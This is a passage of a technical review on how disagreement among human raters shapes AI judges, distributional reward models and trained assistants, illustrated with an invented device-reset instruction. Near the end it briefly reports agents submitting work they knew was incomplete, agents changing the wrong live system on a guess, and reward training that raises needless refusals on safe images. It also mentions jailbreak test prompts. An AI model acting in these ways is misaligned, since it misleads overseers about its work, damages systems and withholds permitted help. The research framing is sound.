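There is better evidence that judges can now register human disagreement, but it comes from other tasks. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human annotators questions about court opinions and dissents. Each could choose one of two positions or answer "Unknown/Hard to Say." The less the humans agreed, the more often the models chose the uncertain option. But when all three annotators gave different answers, one must have chosen "Unknown/Hard to Say," so the models may have been matching human uncertainty as well as disagreement. By contrast, both groups of raters in the reset question may be sure of their choice.

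Disagreement among several models may also reveal splits among human raters that a single model's output does not show. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models labeling texts for research studies disagreed much more on texts that divided human coders. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found a similar pattern when two AI judges graded answers to riddles. When the judges disagreed about an answer, humans also disagreed about whether it was correct 27 percent of the time, 8.4 times the rate when the judges agreed.

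A panel would still miss many human disagreements. The same figures imply that humans disagreed in about 3 percent of the cases where the judges agreed. If the judges agreed on nine cases in ten, those cases would contain about half of the human disagreements. The two judges also shared about two-thirds of their errors. Individual judges rejected 25 to 29 percent of valid answers that differed from the expected one, compared with about 5 percent of answers that humans marked simply as correct. Judges could also reject an answer that follows an unexpected but reasonable reading of an instruction.

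Some of the evidence is unfavorable. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) finds, as its title indicates, that models reproduce people's emotion labels for text better than the uncertainty behind them. It also cites Ni and colleagues' earlier finding that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement.

AI judges also disagree for reasons that resemble the split between literal and purposive raters. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 AI judges' opinions of which answer was better and how the answers differed in particular attributes. Pairs of judges picked different winners 21.8 percent of the time when their attribute judgments conflicted and 14.5 percent of the time when they didn't. In the latter cases, the judges apparently identified the same differences but weighed them differently, just as the literal and purposive raters both see that P is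 a list but disagree about how much that matters. A developer who trains with a single judge adopts the way that judge weighs attributes.

Rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one, make those weights explicit. A rubric for the reset question might give one point for answering in one sentence and one for including every step. The incomplete sentence (L) and the numbered list (P) would each earn one point, and the overlong sentence (M) would earn two. M would win even though 60 percent of the raters prefer P to M. If the rubric instead gave three points for including every step and added two for readability, P would beat M by five points to four. The rubric's author would settle the dispute by choosing the criteria and their points.

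Checking a judge against human raters may not correct it, because the check can favor whichever reading most raters share. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which presents a statistical test of whether a judge can replace human annotators, simulated a larger and a smaller group with different views. Judges that followed the larger group usually passed, while those that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool. Researchers who want each group represented can use variants of the test.

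Which group is larger also depends on whom developers recruit. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares AI judges with separate pools of annotators and finds that the pools disagree substantially on individual items, although this disagreement doesn't show up in small leaderboards. A judge that reads instructions literally could pass a check against one pool and fail against another.

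## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A distributional reward model predicts how likely an answer is to get each possible score, instead of predicting a single score. On the reset question, an accurate one would give P, the numbered list, a 60 percent chance of scoring 10 and a 40 percent chance of scoring 0, and would predict that M, the overlong sentence with every step, will almost certainly score 7. A single-score model reduces these predictions to 6 and 7, and Zhang and colleagues found that the gap between such scores does not help identify pairs of answers that raters disagree about.

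### Training on comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues train distributional models on ordinary comparisons, without any label for the cause of a disagreement. In their mean-and-variance form, the model outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each answer, which together define a bell curve of possible scores. A comparison then works like drawing one score from each answer's curve and choosing the answer with the higher draw. The difference between two independent draws also follows a bell curve, so

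P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. When a rater chooses A, the training penalty is −log of this probability, as in Bradley–Terry fitting.

Suppose the model gives A a mean of 1 and B a mean of 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. It then predicts that 76 percent of raters prefer A. If only 60 percent do, the average penalty is 0.74. Raising A's standard deviation to 3 lowers the penalty to 0.67, but so does narrowing the gap between the means to 0.36. A single pair is therefore not enough to tell whether raters disagree sharply about A or barely prefer it. The model has to learn the spread from many pairs, in which an answer with a wide spread beats strong answers and loses to weak ones more often than its mean would suggest.

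The categorical form does not assume a bell curve. Developers choose a set of evenly spaced scores, and the model outputs a probability for each. The predicted chance that A beats B is the total probability of the combinations in which A has the higher score, plus half the probability of a tie. For P and L, the single sentence that omits most of the steps, the combinations are:

| | L scores 0 (60%) | L scores 10 (40%) |
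|---|---|---|
| **P scores 10 (60%)** | 36%, P wins | 24%, tie |
| **P scores 0 (40%)** | 24%, tie | 16%, L wins |

The model predicts that P beats L 36 + 24 = 60 percent of the time, which matches the raters' share. It also predicts 60 percent for P over M and for M over L, so the true spreads fit all three shares exactly. The fit would be just as good if everyone scored M at 1 or at 9, because comparisons record only M's rank.

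The spread represents hidden context, so P's spread should remain for as long as raters disagree about P, however many comparisons are collected. If the model were only short of data, it would become more certain as comparisons accumulated.

### Independent draws

Both forms treat the two scores in a comparison as independent, which is wrong for the reset question because a rater who scores P at 10 scores L at 0. The categorical form happens to match the three shares anyway, but the mean-and-variance form can match them closely only by giving nearly all the spread to either P or L, the two disputed answers. For example, it could give P a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 1, while M and L have means of 0 and −0.004 and standard deviations of 0.01. All three predicted shares are then about 60 percent, but L looks as uncontroversial as M, although raters disagree about L exactly as much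 as they do about P. Giving the spread to L instead fits equally well.

The assumption also causes errors when two answers are similar. Suppose literal raters score L at 10 and a slightly vaguer version of it at 9, while purposive raters score the two at 1 and 0. Every rater prefers L, but with independent draws L would win only 76 percent of the time, because the model can compare a purposive score for L with a literal score for the vaguer version. To predict a unanimous preference, the model has to make the spreads narrower than they really are.

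### Measuring hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues summarize the effect of hidden context on a dataset with a version of r², the usual measure of how much variation a model explains:

r² = (variance of the means) / (variance of the means + average variance within each answer's spread)

The value of r² is 1 if every answer has a single certain score, and it falls toward 0 as disagreement about each answer grows relative to the differences between answers. With the reset scores, the answers' means are 4, 7 and 6, which have a variance of about 1.6. The variance within each answer is 24 for L and P and 0 for M, which averages 16. So r² is about 0.09, and differences between raters account for about 91 percent of the variation.

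They tested the measure on HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which raters judged half of the comparisons for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. A model trained on both halves together is not given the standard each rater applied, so the standard is hidden context. The mean-and-variance form gave an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness half, 0.77 on the harmlessness half and 0.53 on the two combined. The categorical form gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41.

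Both forms detected the mixture, but the same value can come from different kinds of data. The categorical form gave 0.53 on data with one objective, and the mean-and-variance form gave 0.53 on data with two. A developer who computed 0.53 for a new dataset could not tell from that figure whether its raters were applying different standards. The measure is useful for comparing datasets, or parts of one dataset, using the same form of model.

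If developers know which standard produced each label, they can train two models and combine them openly. Often they don't know, as Siththaranjan and colleagues noted of raters who interpret their labeling instructions differently. A similar problem arises when a literal rater and a purposive rater are both asked to pick the better answer. The HH-RLHF test is an easier case because the researchers mixed two separately collected sets of labels and knew in advance that there was a difference to find.

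### Ranking answers by their worst likely score

Developers can also use the spread to rank answers cautiously, by a low quantile instead of the mean. One such quantile is the score an answer would fall below only 1 percent of the time. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick an assistant into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they paired a safe answer with a harmful one and counted how often a reward model preferred the harmful one. They also measured how often the model agreed with raters about which of two answers to a harmless prompt was more helpful.

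| Reward model | Training labels | Preferred the harmful answer | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

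Ranking by the 1 percent quantile cut the rate of preferring harmful answers from 25.1 percent under the standard model to 13.4 percent, while agreement on helpfulness fell from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Without this cautious ranking, both distributional models preferred harmful answers more often than the standard model, so the improvement came entirely from the ranking. One prompt asked for an article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean than the refusal, but also a wider spread, so the article's low quantile fell below the refusal's.

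Caution is appropriate here because one objective should take priority. If a request is dangerous, an answer that scores badly on harmlessness should lose, however helpful it is. Neither side has such priority on the reset question. The table below applies the same rule to the earlier invented scores, assuming the model has learned each spread correctly.

| Response to the reset question | Average score | 1% quantile |
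|---|---|---|
| Commit to L | 4 | 0 |
| Commit to P | 6 | 0 |
| Blend, if M is readable | 7 | 7 |
| Blend, if M is unreadable | 3 | 3 |
| Hedge with a vague sentence about the manual | 2.4 | 2 |
| Enumerate, giving both L and P | 4.8 | 0 |
| Clarify by asking the customer | 4 | 4 |

Among L, P and M, the rule picks M even when M is so hard to follow that both groups score it 3. Six in ten raters consider P a perfect answer, but the other four give it 0, and the 1 percent quantile depends only on those four. Risk aversion is therefore one way to end up with compromise answers, even bad ones. If the developers used these quantiles as rewards with β = 1, an assistant that started out equally likely to give L, P and M would end up giving M 91 percent of the time.

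The rule also ranks the vague sentence about the manual above P. Only the clarifying question, which each group rates 4, ranks above the unreadable blend. As shown earlier, averaging favored a hedge only when a wrong answer was much worse than a useless one, but under the 1 percent quantile, a hedge can rank above any answer that a small group dislikes.

The group can be very small. If 98 raters in 100 scored P at 10 and two scored it at 0, P would average 9.8, but its 1 percent quantile would be 0, whether those two raters were reading the instruction literally or being careless.

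*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a less cautious rule, ranking answers by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations. P's standard deviation is about 4.9, so its score falls from 6 to about 4. P still loses to a blend that everyone scores 7, but it now beats one that everyone scores 3. Across the paper's tests, the model chose the best of several candidate answers only 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points more often with this rule than with the mean alone.

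These results depend on learning the spreads correctly. If a mean-and-variance model trained only on L, M and P gave nearly all the spread to P, the 1 percent quantile would rank M first, but if it gave nearly all the spread to L, P would narrowly come first. The same comparisons could lead to a blend or to a commitment.

### Detecting disputed pairs

Some datasets record ties and the strength of each preference, which Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss ignores. Zhang and colleagues extended the mean-and-variance model to use both. In their version, a rater reports a tie if the two scores differ by less than 0.5, a slight preference if they differ by 0.5 to 1.5, and a significant preference if they differ by more than 1.5. The two bell curves give a probability for each label, and training brings these probabilities close to the shares of raters who gave each label.

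Recording how strongly raters prefer an answer helps distinguish strong disagreement from indifference. Suppose two raters strongly prefer one answer and two strongly prefer the other. On another pair of answers, the raters split the same way, but their preferences are slight. A plain comparison records both pairs as two votes to two. When the labels include strength, the reward model must predict a wide spread of scores to fit the first pair and a narrow one to fit the second.

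Zhang and colleagues also dropped the assumption that scores are independent. During training, they set the correlation between two answers' scores in proportion to the share of raters who called the pair a tie, reasoning that raters judge similar answers alike. This addresses the problem with L and its vaguer version, but not the one with L and P. The scores of L and P move in opposite directions, and a correlation based on the share of ties cannot be negative. If the model could represent a negative correlation, equal spreads for L and P would fit all three 60 percent shares exactly.

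To find disputed pairs, they looked for score distributions with similar means and large standard deviations. For HelpSteer2, they also trained a categorical model to predict the share of raters who gave each score from 1 to 5. The table gives each model's score on the earlier test for detecting strong disagreement, where guessing would score 0.5.

| Distributional model | Detection, MultiPref | Detection, HelpSteer2 | Accuracy, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 |
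|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance, Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss | 0.549 | 0.573 | 53% | 57% |
| Mean and variance, with ties and strength | 0.615 | 0.582 | 66% | 68% |
| Categorical, trained on 1–5 scores | – | 0.648 | – | 66% |

Models trained with the earlier loss detected some disputes but predicted individual raters' preferences little better than chance on MultiPref. Models trained with Zhang and colleagues' version detected more disputes and were about as accurate as single-score models.

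These detection scores are modest. Raters disagreed strongly on about 11 percent of MultiPref pairs. Suppose a developer uses the model with a score of 0.615 to flag the 11 percent that look most disputed. If the model's ratings for disputed and undisputed pairs follow bell curves of equal width, about 19 percent of the flagged pairs will really be disputed, compared with 11 percent if pairs were flagged at random. The developer would also miss about four in five disputed pairs. For the categorical model on HelpSteer2, where 15 percent of pairs are strongly disputed, about 27 percent of the flags would be right.

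The categorical model's measure of disagreement multiplies the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5, so it also misses splits that don't include both scores. If four literal raters scored P at 2 and six purposive raters scored it at 5, a perfectly accurate model would give P a disagreement score of zero, because nobody gave it a 1.

Another method keeps a single score and changes only the training penalty. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, asked a language model to judge each pair ten times and turned the verdicts into a margin, which is 1 if they are unanimous, 0.2 if they split six to four and 0 if they split evenly. The penalty becomes −log σ(gap − margin), where the gap is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. Training therefore pushes the scores further apart on a unanimous pair than on a split one.

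They tested this on 150 pairs. Three annotators estimated how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the researchers correlated the average estimates with the reward model's predictions. On prompts with several acceptable answers, the margin raised the correlation from 0.572 to 0.626. On prompts with one correct answer, the correlation barely changed, from 0.802 to 0.799. The gain is small, and the annotators were guessing what other people would choose. The ten verdicts also came from a single model, so they would show a split between literal and purposive readings only if that model gave some verdicts based on each reading. Even a perfect margin would reduce a firm split to a narrow gap in scores, which looks the same as a mild preference.

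### What comparisons leave undetermined

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* proves that no number of pairwise comparisons can fully determine a mean-and-variance model. Adding the same number to every mean changes no prediction, as with Bradley–Terry scores. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number also changes no prediction, because the multiplier cancels in the formula. A Bradley–Terry model does not have this second ambiguity, because its formula fixes the amount of noise.

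Neither change affects which answer to a prompt has the highest 1 percent quantile. But raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so a model could double the means and standard deviations for one prompt, leave those for another alone, and still predict every comparison correctly. This is a problem for a developer who wants to compare standard deviations across prompts to find which ones divide people most. In practice, a language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, which limits such rescaling but doesn't rule it out. The strength labels that Zhang and colleagues use also limit it, because their fixed cutoffs of 0.5 and 1.5 set the scale of the scores.

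The proposed repair adds two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, for individual answers, which record whether an answer reaches a low threshold and whether it reaches a high one. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals the shares of yes labels for the low and high thresholds, then

standard deviation = (high threshold − low threshold) / (z₁ − z₂)

mean = low threshold + z₁ × standard deviation

Two thresholds are enough to find the two unknowns, the mean and the standard deviation. Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 7, and that 84 percent of an answer's scores are at least 4 and 50 percent are at least 7. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ is 0, so the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 3. If only 69 percent were at least 4, the mean would still be 7 but the standard deviation would be about 6.

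The repair assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but P's scores do not. Sixty percent of raters score P at 10, so the same 60 percent reach both the low and high thresholds. Then z₁ equals z₂, and the formula divides by zero. If sampling error made the shares 62 and 58 percent, the formula would give a standard deviation of about 29 and a mean of about 13 on a scale that ends at 10.

In the experiments, the researchers created the anchors by scoring each answer with an existing reward model or an AI judge instead of using raters, then setting the thresholds at a low and a high quantile of those scores. Each answer's two labels therefore came from a single score and contained no disagreement among people. The comparisons did contain disagreement, as soft labels, but the spread that the new model learned may partly reflect how hard the scores were to predict.

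The anchors still improved reward models' accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test. With a three-billion-parameter model and MultiPref data, the ordinary mean-and-variance model scored 73.2 percent, and the anchored ones scored between 78.4 and 82.1 percent. Results were less consistent on PPE-P, another test, where one anchored model reached 58.2 percent, compared with 59.3 percent for a plain Bradley–Terry model with soft labels. The anchors also weakened the strong correlation between predicted means and standard deviations. Neither test measures whether the predicted spread matches the spread among raters.

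The paper also used the spread to choose among several candidate answers, and choosing by lower quantiles gave better results. Those results were scored by another reward model that predicts a single score, so they don't show whether the cautious choices served people who disagreed.

### Spreads with more than one peak

A bell curve has one peak, so it represents the 60–40 split over P as a broad hump centered on 6, a score that no rater gave. *PRISM* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026), which is unrelated to the PRISM dataset of ratings, instead uses a mixture of several bell curves to distinguish two causes of conflicting judgments. Qualified raters may have different priorities, which should produce separate curves. Or raters may be unsure because a case is ambiguous or beyond their expertise, which should widen a curve.

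First, eight small scoring heads on top of a fixed language model each learn to predict a mean and a standard deviation for every answer's score. The heads compete to predict the same comparisons. When a head's standard deviation for a pair is large, its predicted chance that either answer is preferred moves toward 50 percent and the pair has less influence on its means, so each head specializes in the comparisons it can predict. The heads then stay fixed while a router learns how much weight to give each one, based on the prompt and any added context.

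Zhou and colleagues also found that the heads split into groups whose preferences were strongly negatively correlated on RPR, a dataset that Pitis and colleagues designed so that preferences reverse when the context changes. On HelpSteer2, the heads' preferences were mostly positively correlated. The average standard deviation was about 25 percent higher on unfamiliar test data than on familiar data, as expected if it measures uncertainty.

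This is some evidence that a mixture can separate opposite standards that a single score would merge, but the experiments used existing datasets to simulate inconsistent raters. RPR was designed to contain reversals, and the full method also received labels describing the context. It averaged 83.2 percent accuracy on RPR, compared with 65.9 percent for a single-score model without those labels. An earlier mixture method with the labels reached 82.2 percent, so the labels may account for much of the improvement.

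Zhou and colleagues also trained assistants with these rewards. Each answer's reward was the predicted probability that it would beat a fixed baseline answer, and the resulting assistants scored higher on a general benchmark than those trained on a single score. For the reset question, the choice of baseline would determine which answer the reward favors. If the baseline were the vague sentence about the manual, every rater would prefer M to it but only six in ten would prefer P, so the reward would favor M. If the baseline were M, P would beat it 60 percent of the time, while another copy of M would only tie, so the reward would favor P.

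Wang and colleagues predict the spread without assuming it has a particular shape. Their diffusion reward model starts from random noise and refines it in steps into a score, guided by a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Repeating this 32 times gives 32 scores, whose distribution can have any number of peaks.

The model's scores were compared with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, where raters often disagreed widely. For helpfulness, 43 percent of answers received ratings that differed by two points or more, and 24 percent received both low and high ratings.

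| Human ratings of an answer | Model outputs with several peaks, helpfulness | Model outputs with several peaks, correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Within one point of each other | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Two or more points apart | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Both low and high | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The outputs had several peaks more often when raters disagreed, but they also had several peaks for more than a third of the answers on which raters nearly agreed. When an output has several peaks, the chance that the answer's helpfulness ratings differ by two points or more therefore rises only from 43 percent to about 53 percent, and the chance that the answer received both low and high ratings rises from 24 to about 34 percent.

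For helpfulness, the model's predicted score distributions were closer to the human ones than a baseline that used the same average distribution for every answer. For correctness, the baseline was closer on two of the three distance measures, so the model's advantage was uncertain.

### Two readings or a hard question

A predicted variance alone cannot distinguish a split between two readings from difficulty in judging an answer. Suppose the device has an obscure fault, and some raters are unsure about an answer that diagnoses it, so they choose scores across the middle of the scale. The variance may be the same as for an answer on which raters split between 3 and 8 because they read an instruction differently. Developers should respond differently to these cases, because better-informed raters would help with the diagnosis but would not settle what the business meant by "Answer in one sentence."

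The number of peaks can help if unsure raters choose middling scores, but not if raters are confident and some of them are mistaken. If six raters in ten think the diagnosis is right and score it 10, and the other four think it is wrong and score it 0, their scores have the same distribution as P's. Wang and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, with multiple peaks about as common in disputes over correctness as in disputes over helpfulness.

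Even Zhou and colleagues' distinction does not clearly classify the reset question. They count ambiguity as a source of uncertainty that should widen a curve, as it would if raters were unsure what "one sentence" requires. But the literal and purposive raters in the example are each sure of their choice, so their judgments should produce separate curves, even though an ambiguous instruction caused the split.

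To distinguish readings from mistakes, developers would need to compare the same raters across prompts. A rater who reads the reset instruction literally may well do the same with a word limit or a required format, whereas a rater's opinion about an obscure fault predicts little about other questions. The mean-and-variance, categorical and diffusion models do not receive the rater's identity, so they cannot use this pattern. A mixture could find it indirectly if one head learned to predict literal choices on many kinds of prompt, but Zhou and colleagues did not test for this. Zhang and colleagues' categorical model picked the 50 WildBench prompts mentioned earlier, but only 8 of them were underspecified, so it did not single out interpretation either.

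## What trained assistants do after split feedback

### Five ways to handle the same ratings

Ali and colleagues ran the most direct test of how aggregation changes a trained model. They trained the same seven models on the same people's ratings and varied how they handled disagreement. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five AI responses to prompts about gender, using a five-point scale for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, helpfulness and stereotypical bias. This gave 27,375 ratings, 5,475 of them for toxicity. About three people rated each of the 1,761 responses, and their ratings differed about 85 percent of the time.

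The researchers turned the toxicity ratings into pairs, treating the better-rated response as the preferred one, and trained the models on five versions of this data with direct preference optimization. An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, then scored the toxicity of the models' responses from 0 to 1. The table shows the average change in toxicity compared with the same models without this training. The set sizes are estimates from the paper's totals before pairing.

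| Treatment of disagreement | Ratings or labels in the set | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 5,475 | −0.242 |
| Average each response's ratings and round | up to 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Keep the most common rating | up to 1,761 | −0.158 |
| Keep one rater's rating | up to 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Keep only responses with unanimous ratings | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53 percent more than majority voting did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information that majority voting discards.

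The amount of data alone may explain the 53 percent just as well. The paper describes equal-sized sets when comparing demographic groups and when comparing two training algorithms, but not for this comparison. The set with one rater per response contains uncombined individual ratings, like the full set, but only about a third as many. It still represents the whole pool of raters, because people with minority views supply the rating for their share of the responses. The gap between these two sets was 0.096, slightly more than the 0.084 gap between the full set and majority voting.

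The number of labels can't fully explain the results, because averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, with at most a third as many labels. Averaging doesn't preserve disagreement either, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 produce the same label as three ratings of 3. Its advantage over voting more likely comes from using all three ratings to estimate how toxic a response is.

With so few raters, voting often produces no winner. If three people rate a response 1, 3 and 4, no rating is the most common. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), the extended version of the paper, reports that the researchers broke such ties at random, which amounts to picking one rater. This would explain why majority voting and the one-rater set gave such similar results. A vote among twenty-five raters might have done much better.

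The consensus set's poor result is also hard to interpret, since it had so few examples.

The judge's scores seem reasonably sound, since two human experts who assessed 50 responses agreed with it about 85 percent of the time on toxicity and emotional awareness. But a toxicity score doesn't measure whether a milder response was still useful. Enthusiasts had also modified all seven models to remove their safety restrictions, so there was more toxicity to reduce than in an ordinary assistant.

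### What carries over to the reset question

The experiment shows that developers can get noticeably different models from the same raters. The gap between models trained on every rating and models trained on the raters' vote was more than twice the 0.035 gap between models trained on women's ratings and models trained on men's. If the same holds for instructions, how a developer combines ratings could matter as much as whether the raters tend to read instructions literally or by their purpose.

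Ali and colleagues' raters disagreed about which responses were toxic, but a developer can still treat less toxicity as better. All five training sets made the models less toxic, so the set that reduced toxicity most looked best. We can't carry over the direction of that effect to the reset question, where no direction is better for all raters. Moving an assistant further toward P, the numbered list, satisfies the purposive raters but not the literal ones.

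The results also don't show whether a model blended or committed. An average fall of 0.158 could mean that every response became a little milder, or that about one response in six changed from maximally toxic to harmless. The researchers also generated responses deterministically, so each model gave only its most likely wording. An assistant that had learned to give P 60 percent of the time might then produce the same answer as one that had learned to give it 98 percent of the time. A tester would have to sample many answers to the same question to tell them apart.

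### Training on two standards at once

In another experiment, Ali and colleagues pooled pairs based on toxicity with pairs based on emotional awareness, which they defined as correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions. As in the earlier test on HH-RLHF, the standard used for each pair is hidden context.

| Pairs used in training | Change in toxicity | Change in emotional awareness |
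|---|---|---|
| Toxicity only | −0.243 | 0.068 |
| Emotional awareness only | −0.146 | 0.083 |
| Both | −0.159 | 0.084 |

The models trained on both standards behaved almost exactly like those trained on emotional awareness alone. On toxicity, the pooled models reached only −0.159, while the midpoint between the two single-standard results was about −0.195. Participants had supplied equally many ratings for each standard, so this is a hint that one standard can dominate a mixture without making up most of the ratings.

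This evidence is only suggestive, because the two standards mostly agree. Training on either one improved both scores, though participants rated about a fifth of the emotionally aware responses as toxic. Literal and purposive raters would pull an assistant in opposite directions on the reset question, and the outcome could be quite different.

### Rewarding the answer or the reasoning

Developers can also change what earns the reward. Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tested this in *HumblePRM* with images that have two possible interpretations, such as unlabeled capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs. If a user asks how to store the capsules, the model has to choose one interpretation or decline.

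The models wrote each response in three parts: a description of the image, a judgment about whether the image showed enough to support an answer, and the reply itself. Reddy and colleagues trained two small reward models on the same 3,000 examples, one to predict only whether the final reply was right and the other to predict this for each part. They then used each reward model to train Qwen 3.5 2B, a small open model that handles images and text, and did the same with the larger Gemma 4 E4B.

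| Model | Declined because the image was ambiguous | Accuracy on clear images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 48.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen, outcome reward | 48.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen, reward for each part | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Gemma, before training | 59.0% | 60.1% |
| Gemma, outcome reward | 55.4% | 62.6% |
| Gemma, reward for each part | 63.6% | 63.2% |

The first column covers 931 ambiguous pairs of images and prompts, and a response counted only if the model declined and gave the ambiguity as its reason. Rewarding outcomes did not change Qwen's rate and lowered Gemma's, though it improved both models on clear images. Rewarding each part raised the rate for both. The outcome reward had also learned that declining was right for ambiguous images, so a preference for confident replies in the training labels does not explain its failure. Reddy and colleagues attribute the failure to the use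 of a single verdict, which can't show whether a model misread an image or read it correctly and then claimed too much.

The lack of change under the outcome reward depends on how the judge scored responses. Reddy and colleagues also had the same judge, GPT-5.4, apply a different rubric. Under that rubric, the original Qwen model abstained on 21.8 percent of ambiguous images, the outcome-trained version on 72.5 percent and the version rewarded for each part on 91.1 percent. They warn against comparing rates across the two rubrics, but the second set of results alone would suggest that outcome rewards greatly increase abstention. On clear, safe images, where abstention is needless, the rate rose from 0.3 percent to 11.7 percent with the outcome reward and 4.8 percent with the reward for each part.

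The firmer finding is that rewarding each part did better on ambiguous images under both rubrics. Even so, Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat the training to measure how much results vary between runs, and no humans checked the ambiguity labels or the judge's decisions. The models were also trained on 1,000 worked examples first, so some of their difference from the original models may come from that stage.

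These rewards involved no disagreement between raters, because AI models wrote the training examples and each label depended on whether the researchers had asked for a sound step or a flawed one. The result is still relevant to the reset question. An outcome reward gives P the same credit whether the assistant worked out what the business wanted or simply favors lists. Rewarding the reasoning could separate these cases, but someone would have to decide which reasoning was correct, and the literal and purposive raters would disagree about that too.

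### How often assistants ask

Most evidence about behavior comes from testing finished assistants. *Knowing but Not Showing* gave ten models ambiguous factual questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each of the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. The models typically answered more than 95 percent of the time. Claude 3.5 models were the most likely to ask a clarifying question, but did so for at most about 5 percent of the ambiguous questions. The models asked even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages.

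When asked whether questions were ambiguous, most of the same models correctly labeled about 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. They did worse on unambiguous questions, and many tended to call questions ambiguous whether they were or not, so some of their correct labels reflect that habit. The test instructions also told the models to answer directly, which may have discouraged them from asking clarifying questions.

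An answer rate of 95 percent includes answers that cover several readings, such as one that names all three actresses, so assistants may commit to a single reading less often than that. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that research a topic and write long reports, separates some of these cases. Its judge records whether the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of noticing the ambiguity. The table shows where each response to an ambiguous request would probably fall.

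| Behavior | *Knowing but Not Showing* | *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* |
|---|---|---|
| Commit | Answer | No recognition |
| Commit after stating the assumption | Answer | Stated assumption |
| Blend | Answer | No recognition |
| Hedge | Answer | No recognition |
| Enumerate | Answer | Stated assumption |
| Clarify | Question | Question |

Neither scheme can distinguish an answer that blends the two readings from one that follows a single reading, so we can't use either to answer the main question about training on split labels. To tell these answers apart, a judge would need to know what each reading requires and check the answer against both.

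Stating an assumption is also useful, though it is not among the five original categories. The assistant still chooses one reading, but the user can see the choice and object to it. A customer resetting a device could not correct a mistaken assumption about the business, although an employee who reviewed the conversation could.

Assistants can also commit to one answer when reliable sources conflict. *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* tested four models on 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts. No model reliably acknowledged the disputes, and having the models reason before answering hurt more than it helped. Because these disputes are about facts, they resemble the question about Malaysia's independence more than the instruction to answer in one sentence.

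### Agents that act on a guess

Agents, which carry out tasks with tools, vary much more in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks that lacked necessary information, along with a tool for asking the user. In 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The sampling error for GPT-5.2 is about 10 percentage points either way, too small to explain the differences.

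Models that ask more questions don't necessarily ask better ones. *LHAW* (2026), which supplied the tasks for that test, used an AI judge to assess agents' questions. The judge found unnecessary questions in 38 percent of the trials in which GPT-5.2 asked anything. It found that Gemini models instead asked too little in 31 percent of their own such trials. Both rates exclude trials without questions, so they understate how often a model that rarely asks has missed something. The most common fault across models was packing several questions into one.

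Agents also differ in whether they seem to notice a problem before committing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask for help when they need it and sorts their failures by cause. In one group of failures, GPT 5.4 organized its work around the wrong goal from the start in 71 to 73 percent of cases. When Claude had no option to ask, its most distinctive fault was submitting its work even though it recognized that it couldn't complete the task, which happened in 45 percent of its failures. These percentages are shares of failures, so they don't show how often each model failed.

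Committing to the wrong reading is more serious when the agent can change a live computer system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five widely used agent setups on 69 groups of system-administration tasks built from real incidents. Within each group, the correct action stayed the same while the instruction became less clear about what to do, which system to change or how much damage a mistake could cause. Unclear targets were the main reason that agents changed the wrong system, and clues about potential damage had only a weak effect on their behavior.

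Averaged scores favor caution when a wrong answer is much worse than a useless one, so an assistant trained on accurate ratings should ask more questions as the stakes rise. The agents' weak response to higher stakes suggests that their training didn't reflect how much worse a wrong answer can be, or that they failed to apply this to the situation. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

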